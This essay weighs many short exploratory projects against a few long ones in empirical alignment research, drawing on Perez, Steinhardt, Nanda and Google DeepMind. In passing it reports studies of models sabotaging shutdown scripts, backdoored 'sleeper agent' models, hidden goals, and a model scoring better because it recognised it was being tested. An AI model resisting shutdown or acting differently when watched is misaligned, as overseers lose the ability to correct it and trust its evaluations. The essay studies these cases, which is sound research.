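# Many cheap exploratory projects or few deep ones in empirical alignment research

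## What counts as a cheap project and a deep one

Research teams that study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, usually have more ideas than staff. Over a year, a team of four could give two weeks of one person's time to each of about a hundred ideas, put everyone on a single problem, or settle on some mixture. There is no accepted rule for choosing. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini picks his projects from a single text file. He explains in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024) that he adds each new idea to the end of the file and, when he needs another project, skims the list and takes whatever looks most interesting or important. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies the internals of language models, had supervised more than twenty papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), but he still counted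 when to double down and when to pivot among the "far from settled questions".

The projects at issue here belong to empirical alignment research: work that tests, by experiments on real models, whether AI systems act as intended and how developers can get them to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sets it apart from conceptual research, where people can think about a claim and argue over it but no result arrives to settle the matter. Three experiments that Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes give an idea of the range:

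- Researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it.
- Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of maths problems and a way to disable its own shutdown script, which it sometimes used. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.
- Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and looked for a way to stop the model learning the cue without changing the data.

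People designed and ran all three, though AI agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have begun to do such work too.

### Breadth and depth

Researchers who recommend breadth may mean trying many ideas, dropping ideas early, or choosing ideas that differ from one another. A team can easily do one of these without the others. If it tests forty variants of one training recipe, it has tried many ideas, but all forty will fail if the recipe rests on a mistake. A team with only two projects, one on reading a model's internal activity and one on training data, is better protected against that kind of mistake. Trying many ideas also doesn't require dropping them early. Suppose two teams each start twenty projects in January. If one abandons eighteen by March, it can spend the rest of the year on the remaining two, and by December it will look like a team that favors depth. If the other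 slowly continues all twenty, it will have no time for a long project.

Depth can mean spending a long time on one problem or a long time on one method, and this difference matters more for what follows. Schulman (2020) draws nearly the same distinction in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, a guide for new researchers at OpenAI. He calls research goal-driven when someone wants to make a particular thing work for the first time, and idea-driven when someone reads a paper and sees how to improve on it. His own example of goal-driven research comes from graduate school, where he wanted a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run from scratch. He kept that goal but changed his method. He first explored one family of learning algorithms, Q-learning, decided that it did not suit the task, and then worked on another family, policy gradients, until the robot ran.

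Casademunt and Juang did the same on a smaller scale. They kept their question about the misleading cue throughout, but went through several failed methods and several candidate datasets before they found a method that worked. It removed the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. When a team tries ten methods on one problem, an observer could fairly call the project broad or deep.

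The standard example of depth in a method is work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, that people can try to interpret. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping that a good enough decomposition would make many later problems easier. People who argue for depth often treat a reason to spend years on a problem as a reason to spend years on a particular tool, which it doesn't always justify.

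### Pilots, fixed costs and stopping rules

A pilot is a first test of an idea, lasting from an hour to about two weeks, that a team runs to decide whether to continue. Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment projects at Anthropic, recommends in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that new projects begin with experiments that take a day or less, often just 10 to 100 messages typed to a chatbot. Google DeepMind aims for a clear signal within two weeks. A deep project takes a team many months or years before anyone can judge its value.

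Some ideas are unsuitable for a pilot because they require too much setup work before they yield any result. Someone may have to build tools, collect data or learn a literature. Perez's own order of work roughly follows the amount of setup required: first prompt the model, then show it examples, then sample many answers and keep the best, then fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data), and use reinforcement learning only as a last resort, because the runs take longer and the code is more complicated. The amount of setup also depends on what a group already has. Google DeepMind's team points out that an elaborate technique becomes an everyday one for a group that already has the trained components it needs. Each change of direction can require new setup work, and so Nanda, who tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, adds in *My research process* (2025) that people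 who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing.

A time-box is a period of exploration that a team fixes in advance, after which it must decide whether to continue. A stopping rule is a broader term for any condition, set before a project starts, under which the team will end it. For example, "Stop if the method does not beat simple prompting on this dataset" is a stopping rule with no deadline. Both have to be set in advance, since a team three months into an idea it likes can nearly always find a reason to continue.

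Stopping rules require something to measure, which in alignment research is usually success on a proxy task. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, and the team takes success on it as evidence of progress toward a larger goal. In the hidden-goal experiment, for example, the designers wanted to find the goals of powerful future systems. They could not study those systems, so they planted a goal in a current one and checked whether anyone could find it. Google DeepMind considers a proxy task good if success on it would change your mind about progress toward the larger goal.

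A negative result is a finding that a method or hypothesis did not work. Perez tells his collaborators that every experiment is a win as long as they learn from it. A commenter on his post was less sure how much a failure teaches, arguing that abstract ideas are hard to falsify in deep learning and that one failed attempt yields little knowledge that carries over to other cases. The commenter took this as a reason to try many distinct approaches. Schulman explains that a sound idea may show no sign of working if one detail is wrong, while other ideas would fail however long anyone worked on them, and the two look alike from the outside. So the less time a team gave an idea, the weaker its negative result is as evidence against the idea, and dropping ideas early saves time partly by accepting weaker evidence.

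### Who is choosing

A researcher, a team, a funder and a whole field all face some version of this choice, and the right answer for one can be wrong for another. A single researcher can work seriously on only one or two things at a time, and a failed year is a large part of a short career. Schulman suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time, perhaps one day a week, for ideas far from the main project, though he had not tried this himself. A team can put two people on a long problem and two on pilots, and it can share tools so that its members don't each have to build their own. A funder holds a portfolio, the set of projects it supports at one time, and can accept that most of them will fail if one success makes up for the rest. That does little to help the people whose projects failed.

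The field's portfolio of projects results from each team's separate choices. If a hundred teams each run a wide range of pilots, they may well run the same ones, because, as Schulman warns, researchers who read the same literature arrive at similar ideas. A hundred teams with narrow focuses could cover more ground. Incentives also affect which projects teams choose. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a forum thread, Braun complained that both jobs and funding favour unambitious research. A commenter agreed about jobs, since AI companies steer people toward current problems, but disagreed about funding.

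*Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, accounts for 34.9% of them, red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Nearly all the papers come from machine-learning and language-processing venues. The counts miss work that researchers publish only as blog posts or company reports, so the true share of the small topics is probably higher. The field is also small enough for a few decisions to change its mix of work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's team now follows.

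### Judging what a project was worth

Nobody can accurately compare what finished alignment research projects achieved with the resources they used, though that would be the obvious way to settle the argument between breadth and depth.

Citations are the usual proxy for value in science, but they are a poor one in alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four canonical alignment papers, picked partly for having more than 1,000 citations each. Most of them concern training models from human feedback, which also makes commercial chatbots more useful, so anyone building a chatbot had reason to cite them whether or not they cared about safety. Citations also miss work that never becomes a paper. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, peer-reviewed publication cannot keep pace with the field, and the time it takes to write papers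 deters researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Counting citations can also distort the research being measured. In *Practicing AI research*, the AI researcher Jason Wei attributes some incremental work from 2021 to aiming too hard at conference acceptances, and he calls citations alone a somewhat shallow goal.

Independent checking might work better if it were more common. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share could be as high as 27.8%. Papers also can't usually cite replications that come after them, so the result is weaker evidence that such checks are rare.

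The deeper difficulty is that the systems that matter most do not exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and observing what it did. Researchers have to study proxies and judge how much the results tell them about the real system. Proxies can fail in ways that look like success. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate was roughly 8%. A team that had spent the previous year on a method for lowering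 that score could reasonably have taken the 0% as evidence that the method worked.

Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes their scores as a proxy for a proxy, because researchers turn an abstract property into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number, without calibrating that number against real-world harm. In its survey, 68% of the benchmarks use only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

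Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about empirical work. He thinks much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, because wrong interpretations tend to lead to predictions that further experiments can refute. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that this kind of correction requires failures that do no lasting damage, and that there may be no second try after a wrong verdict on a powerful system. Both can be right, because researchers can check within days whether an intervention lowered a score, but not whether lowering it will help with a system five years away. Choosing among projects depends on that longer-term question, and Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

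The few attempts to estimate the value of research after the fact suggest that this is hard to do. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants that the foundation had made four years earlier. Participants first estimated each grant by two methods, one using pairwise comparisons and the other a tree of reference points. In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion the group mostly agreed, but Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also produce agreement. The agreement was also loose. For one grant, one person's final range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's included negative values. Several of the grants funded policy work or training programmes rather than experiments, but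 nothing suggests that experiments would have been easier to value.

An earlier exercise went worse. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers from the effective altruism movement rate 15 research documents. The ratings varied widely between people and within one person's answers. In the study's forum version, one rater's highest value was about 130,000 times their lowest, and another's was about four trillion times their lowest.

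In the grant exercise, many of the participants put most of the total value on a single grant, in one case 71% of it, and thought a tail of others close to worthless. If alignment projects are like that, a team's record depends mainly on whether it found and finished the one or two that mattered. People disagree about how to do that. Some researchers hold that most ideas fail and pilots take few resources, so a team should try many and drop the weak ones quickly. Others answer that the problems worth solving can be solved only by people who work on them for years, and that a team that drops projects quickly would abandon exactly those. A third view is that the variety should come from the field as a whole, so each team can be as narrow and stubborn as it likes provided that the teams differ enough from one another.

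## The case for many short projects, dropped early

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the most general case for dropping weak ideas quickly in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He had made little progress for more than a year. He usually did the easy parts of a project first, and when he reached the hard part, he often met an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the work he had finished. He replaced this habit with the principle "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate".

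### Doing the doubtful steps first

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method removes a bad behaviour from a model. It needs a dataset, which takes ten days to build and has a 90% chance of being usable. It also needs a model that shows the behaviour. Checking for the behaviour by typing prompts takes a day, and there is a 50% chance that it appears. Both steps have to succeed, so the idea has a 45% chance of surviving them, regardless of their order.

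The order of the two steps changes how long screening takes. If the team builds the dataset first, it spends ten days on every idea and an eleventh day checking the model for nine ideas out of ten, or 10.9 days per idea on average. If it checks the model first, it spends one day on every idea and the other ten days on only half of them, or 6 days on average. In a working year of 240 days, the team could screen about 22 ideas and find about 10 viable projects by building the dataset first, or screen 40 and find about 18 by checking the model first.

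The rule behind this is to divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes, and to start with the step that scores highest. Here the check scores 0.5 per day and the dataset 0.01. The same ratio ranks any number of independent steps, since swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers the average time spent. Steinhardt thought the calculation became intractable beyond two steps because K steps can go in K! different orders, but ranking by the ratio avoids having to compare them all.

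This version assumes that a team learns of a failure only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also gives a version in which failure can show at any moment, with a constant risk per minute. A step that takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t*, and the step with the highest rate goes first. The two versions can give different orders. In one of his examples, a short task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a long one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures show only at the end, the short task should go first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average and the other saves 18. If failures can show at any time, the long task should narrowly go first, at 0.0038 failures per minute against 0.0035. About a third of its failures would show in the first hour.

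A team gains a lot by finding failures early, and much of Steinhardt's practical advice is about how to do that. To find out whether a large dataset will be suitable, a team can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If one component of a system is hard to build, the team can substitute a version that cheats, for instance by looking at the test answers, and see whether the rest of the system works even with that help. He summarizes the approach as "De-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute." After adopting it, he finished a project every four months on average. He expected it to at least double other people's productivity, though he admitted that other changes had helped him too and that the numbers in his examples were made up.

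His essay is mostly about the order of steps within a project, and it sets a higher bar for giving up than "fail fast" suggests. In his illustration, a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed. Before he rules out an approach, he wants a solid argument that it can't work, not just a loss of enthusiasm after a few disappointments. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after a couple of weeks. Perez and Google DeepMind's team apply similar thinking to alignment research but are willing to drop a project on weaker grounds.

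### Tests of a day or less

Perez recommends Steinhardt's essay to his collaborators. In a 2024 interview about how he picks projects, Perez said he sometimes starts with a problem and looks for an approach, and sometimes starts with something that seems to work and figures out later what it is good for. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the second way. His example was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. He had not studied the literature closely. He woke up one day wondering how a model would respond to a question, tried it, and found the answers interesting enough to continue.

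After a day of such experiments he writes up the results and why they might matter, and sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic. He decides whether to continue largely based on their comments. For a more developed plan he writes about two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely, and he names people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as good at spotting this. The note makes up for a weakness of quick experiments, which can show that something works but not that it matters.

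He is wary of slow experiments. If one takes more than a day, researchers can't start it in the evening and read the result the next morning. He also treats a month of work before a project's first experiment as a warning sign and looks for a simpler test that would give similar evidence. He allows that an occasional idea is good enough to justify that much preparation.

Perez finds it hardest to stop projects that make some progress, but too slowly. Continuing always looks worthwhile if the only alternative is doing nothing, so he keeps other possible projects in mind and compares the current one with them. This also makes switching easier emotionally, because he is moving to something that excites him more and does not have to think of the old project as a failure.

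Perez's best example began as a side project. He was spending about a fifth of his time on tests of whether models say they want power or have other undesirable aims. Contractors at the data company Surge wrote the questions, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the tests over the weekend. By Sunday he had a method that could produce hundreds of them, and he put his main project aside. He could compare the two projects because he was already running both. His interviewer, Mikita Balesni of the evaluation group Apollo Research, added that people may need to struggle with a problem for a while before they see how a new capability could solve it. Perez replied that he could have got there faster. Still, the weekend followed weeks or months of slow work on the same question, and a team without that experience might not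 have known what to try.

Perez also claims that each clearly more capable generation of models opens up many easy discoveries. When GPT-3 was new, few alignment researchers worked on language models. After a day or two of trials, he suspected that models could learn from written feedback, and the work led to a paper. He has since urged his collaborators to play with each new capability, such as handling images or running code, as it arrives. He expects quick exploration to yield less in areas that other researchers have already studied heavily, such as attacks on image classifiers, and where the uncertainty is conceptual. His team's "sleeper agents" project tested whether safety training removes bad behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model. Before the project was designed, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what behaviour would be worth demonstrating.

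### Two weeks, extended once

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published something closer to rules than the habits Perez described. The team recommends a time-box for every exploration. Until it ends, researchers can follow their curiosity, as long as they stop every few days to ask what they have found. The team itself aims for two weeks and drops a direction that shows no promise by then. When the time is up, it advises researchers to look for a proxy task that their findings help with, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to continue, they can set one more fixed period, but the team advises against a second extension. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that most of the things a researcher could do are not fruitful, so "You need a thing that helps you fail fast."

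The proxy task can come at the end of a project. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, began with only a general question about what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, word by word, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to check its work. The base model could continue quite well from "Wait" once the word was supplied. So perhaps it could already backtrack, and training had mostly taught it when to do so. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model did the writing and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had not planned this test when they started, but it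 could have counted against their hypothesis.

The team also tells researchers to try the simplest method first, and to spend a few days prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and making basic adjustments to its internal activity before they build anything elaborate. For example, Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests with an adjustment computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

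The Google DeepMind team makes one exception to its rules, for Jack Lindsey's group of five at Anthropic, which explores more freely. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In one project he supervised, Christina Lu and others spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They had no concrete tasks until they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. One task was then to use the pattern to make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the group had looked for such tasks from the beginning. It attributes the group's success to good research taste and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find, and doubts that many readers have both. But a strict limit of two weeks plus one two-week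 extension could well have ended the Assistant project before it produced anything.

### A cheap method that was enough

The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows how much a simple method can achieve. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was something like a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment that the team built for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting new problems and then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that requesting another problem would shut it down before it could finish the task.

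Methods that examine a model's internals were expensive to use on a model of that size, so the researchers first read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When it did not comply, it kept writing that it had to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model was unsure which instruction came first. They tested the idea by rewording the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

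| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the way to comply is to keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

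The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or read the script, so the low figure in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged its shutdown 93% of the time. The third version settled which instruction had priority and also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes misinterpreted accepting shutdown as issuing no more commands. Clearing up this confusion may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%. The reworded instructions also removed the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

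Google DeepMind's team stopped there because reading and prompting had answered its question. The behaviour depended so heavily on wording that the environment did not give good evidence of a survival drive. The team did not claim that its instructions would work everywhere, and even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and they also worked less well than the team's instructions when the team tried them in its own environment.

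Later work mostly fits the team's conclusion. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and the behaviour again varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Thorstad's critical review of the arguments about shutdown, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), finds that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remains under clear instructions. The most forceful wording reduced even Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted despite Google DeepMind's wording.

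In the comments on the team's write-up, one reader raised a harder objection, arguing that avoiding shutdown is worrying even without a survival drive. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task, the reader said, is already reasoning in the way that could lead more capable systems to seek power, and developers can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that the results show only this narrow, task-bound reasoning and add no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation, though they don't rule one out. The quick method settled what this one environment showed, but the two still disagreed about what to expect from later models.

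### The charge of chasing quick wins

One objection to two-week limits is that they favour small, safe results. The most important discoveries in basic science may come from open-ended work whose value nobody could have predicted, and a few of them may be worth more than all the rest together. A team that stops every project without early promise could miss those discoveries. Google DeepMind's response to this objection is "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much weight to give it, but they agree that some part of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity.

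They argue that an additional researcher will probably do more good with practical work. Many researchers most enjoy curiosity-driven science, so they expect it to attract more people than its value justifies. They admit that they find it hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious kind of interpretability is. They also argue that praise for persistence overlooks the harder problem, which is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones" rather than persevering with them. Someone who spends many months on a difficult direction may eventually succeed or may waste the time.

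They also soften the rule considerably. A researcher can keep the same hard problem for as long as they like and try a new approach to it every two weeks. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of network, should have longer periods. Readers who dislike deadlines can treat two weeks as a check-in, after which they may deliberately choose to continue if they still have ideas or see progress. This check-in rule is much weaker than allowing a single extension. It would have let the Assistant project continue, but it would also allow most of the projects the stricter rule is meant to stop, because researchers who like an idea rarely run out of things to try.

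### Experience and data

One argument for short projects is that researchers can't rank ideas well in advance. Perez finds that the value of a direction often depends on details that nobody can discuss usefully until someone has run a first experiment, and Nanda's remark that most directions are fruitless also comes from experience. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how structural biology laboratories divide their resources among projects, used simulations to estimate that the laboratories' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. This is good evidence that finding out which projects are promising is worth the effort. But structural biologists know when they have worked out the shape of a molecule, while an alignment team after two weeks has only a result on a proxy task, and the simulations don't show how far to trust that result.

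The argument from changing models relies on examples. Perez cites GPT-3 and the capabilities that followed it. Google DeepMind points out that researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently under test, but saw only minor signs of it before 2025, when it suddenly became possible to study. Both accounts are believable, but the discoveries were also easy for other people to make, and one reader of Perez's interview objected that someone else would probably have done such projects anyway. The Google DeepMind team's own advice reflects this problem by favouring new findings that few people have noticed over ones that everybody is already discussing. If the argument is right, it is a stronger reason to move quickly when a new model appears than to drop a question that several generations of models have left open.

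The claim that researchers persist too long has the least evidence behind it. Google DeepMind states it as the team's opinion, without figures, and Steinhardt relies on the months he lost himself. Such experience is also biased, because people who stay with a bad idea for a year eventually find out and remember it, while those who drop a good idea after two weeks usually never learn what it would have become unless another team succeeds with it. Researchers would therefore have more stories about persisting too long even if they made both mistakes equally often. Proponents of the claim also sometimes infer too much from it, because a team can avoid persisting too long by setting a firm stopping rule and still work on only one project at a time.

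## The case for a few problems pursued for years

Researchers who favour long projects think that the ideas teams drop after two weeks include some of the field's most valuable work. Their strongest argument is that plenty of people can work on a problem that shows some sign of progress within days, and some probably already do. Many of the remaining problems need months of learning, building or confusion before any result appears, and a team that insists on early signs of progress will never spend that long on them.

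The guide *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* advises researchers to work on "Hamming problems", the most important problems in their field, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming. According to the guide, the most common failure among alignment researchers is to look for clever ways to avoid the hard part, usually by leaving it to some future AI and trying to align only that AI.

### Work that someone else would have done

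One reader of Perez's 2024 interview left a long comment criticising how he chooses projects, mainly to warn others against copying him. The reader summarised Perez's method as starting from what looks quick and easy while listening to what everyone else is talking about, and argued that this should reliably produce papers and discussion but "basically-zero counterfactual impact". Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. If another group would have published the same finding four months later, the project gave the field that finding four months sooner, however many people cite it.

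The interview partly supports this critic. Perez said that he does not have especially strong intuitions about alignment and is less opinionated than other people about which areas matter. He often takes up a topic because people he respects treat it as important. Other researchers hear the same conversations, and some of them will think of the same first experiment.

Perez replied in the comments that anyone who dislikes his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He thinks that at least some existing research agendas are promising and that too few people are carrying them out, so a fast, competent team could double the amount of good work on one of them. In the interview, he had said that people often discuss an area for a long time before anyone runs an experiment. If he is right, the field needs execution more than ideas, and a project can be valuable even if many people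 could have thought of it. He accepted that someone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or overstaffed should not work the way he does.

He also tries to avoid duplication. When another group seems to be doing something similar, he suggests a half-hour conversation, and he almost always finds that its problem is somewhat different. If the problem is the same and the group has made progress, he would join them or move on. This helps him avoid duplicating work he knows about, but not work that another group would soon have started.

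Neither of them had counted how often other groups repeat or anticipate such projects. The critic's description also omits the sleeper agents work, which Perez gives as a case where he started from a problem and reasoned back to an experiment. The objection applies to any popular project, whatever its length. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, and a year spent on a method that dozens of them are also improving is as replaceable as a weekend spent on a fashionable prompt. Length helps only indirectly, because most competitors will stay away from a project that needs half a year of preparation.

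### Payoffs that nobody could have named

After Google DeepMind's team published its advice in December 2025, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo challenged its reasoning in a comment. The team wants researchers to begin with a theory of change, an account of how their work would help AI turn out well, and wants the work to pay off within about ten years. Ngo expects this approach to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He gave what he called a provocative version of the claim, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory.

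Interpretability has some smaller examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what an image classifier responds to in 2013, and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones on ImageNet, the standard test. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text, and other people used the discovery to improve a different family of models. Both examples show that understanding can have uses beyond the original question, but both uses made models more capable.

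Another commenter raised this problem with Ngo's argument, writing that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years, so it helped create the danger that alignment researchers now face. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning took off when the field set that goal aside and pursued measurable scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

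The same is true of Newton and Darwin, whom people remember because they succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) acknowledges that its researchers' focus on foundational issues had often left their longer-term path obscure. If Ngo is right, great and hopeless projects should both have an obscure path in their early years.

Ngo had described much of the field as "marginalist", content with small improvements. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the great majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements. He gave examples of work that could by itself prevent a catastrophe, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, or AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from an untrusted model. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought that small steps could still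 greatly reduce the risk, and that a large shift in ideas might reduce it further or might just waste a lot of time.

Ngo then clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought a scientific approach to alignment could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that if it worked, people would know in advance. An engineering approach might also reduce the risk, but only through luck that he would rather not depend on, and it could easily do harm. He considered only two parts of the field robustly good: mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Shah answered that any part of the field, including the scientific ones, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected the engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

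By then they were arguing about whether small steps add up, which matters more to a funder than to a team deciding when to stop. Ngo's original point also makes long projects hard to plan, because if nobody can recognise a breakthrough beforehand, nobody can pick the problem that deserves ten years. His argument supports giving curious people freedom, including the freedom to change their minds, more than it supports committing a team to one plan. Google DeepMind's team also argues that even if powerful AI were twenty years away, long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and researchers get through those steps faster when they can tell whether each one worked.

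### The cost of getting started

Perez recommends quick tests, but he also argues against dividing attention. Every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading papers, attending meetings and learning the code. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, while at 30 hours about ten are useful. Above 60, the researcher has the whole code base in mind, remembers what collaborators said and can build on earlier experiments, so each hour achieves more.

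Taken literally, these figures imply a large loss from splitting time among projects. Going from 30 hours a week to 60 on one project raises the useful time from ten hours to forty, before counting any of the extra benefits, while a beginner who divides 60 hours equally among three projects makes no progress on any of them. But these are round numbers from a conversation, and Perez applied them to beginners, whereas experienced researchers already know much of the background. His own work on automated evaluations also began as a side project.

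His account is also an argument against doing several projects at once, but not against short projects, since a researcher can work 60 hours a week on one idea for two weeks and then do the same with another. The case for longer projects depends on the time each project takes to set up. Suppose a researcher needs a week to become productive on an unfamiliar problem. Preparation then takes up half of a two-week pilot but only about 4% of a six-month project. If preparation takes two weeks, the pilot ends before any useful work begins, and good and bad ideas will look equally unpromising. A team can work on problems like that only if it commits to them without a pilot.

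Perez concedes that such a decision can be right. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. He guesses that the first experiment took competent members of OpenAI's alignment team many months of full-time work. RLHF became a standard way of training chatbots, but nobody would have built it under a rule that demanded results in two weeks.

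He presented RLHF as a possible exception, and one success does not show how many equally demanding preparations led to nothing. Waiting can also take less work than going first. In the same interview, Perez described how OpenAI's fine-tuning service had reduced a once laborious job to a function call, although he still knew of no open-source version of RLHF that was clearly good enough for his outside collaborators. Someone has to do the initial work before others can avoid it, and long projects often produce tools that make other people's pilots possible. But RLHF is an awkward example to use in favor of long projects, because Ngo listed it among the kinds of work he could not confidently call good or bad.

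### Measures that reward the wrong thing

Frequent reviews make researchers depend heavily on their proxy tasks, and Google DeepMind's own team warns that these can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the real aim, and replacing it when it does.

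Critics of short projects argue that regular reviews give researchers a reason to choose the version of their question that will show results by the next review. Each choice may be reasonable, but after a year the team may be working on whatever shows results quickly.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh applies this objection to the kind of work Google DeepMind's team now does. Interpretability researchers can try to learn something real about how a model works or to improve a metric, such as how often the model deceives people. Both matter, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Yogesh expects a team pursuing both to end up pursuing only the metric, because progress on it is easy to see. Studying a model's internals also takes more effort than prompting it, yet has to compete with prompting on the same task, so the projects that survive are the ones that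 beat prompting, regardless of what anyone learned from them.

The essay's example is a method in which one language model describes another model's internal activity in words. Its developers acknowledge that the describing model could make inferences and report structure that is not there. Someone using the method as a monitor might read that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not. Yogesh concludes that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

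The mechanism is plausible, but nothing in the example connects the method's weakness to frequent reviews. The choice is also less stark than the essay suggests. Google DeepMind's team accepts a prediction that follows from an explanation as a proxy task. For example, its members had argued that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If they are right, the model will comply when researchers remove that direction, which they can check. Such a test produces a number and can also show that the explanation is wrong.

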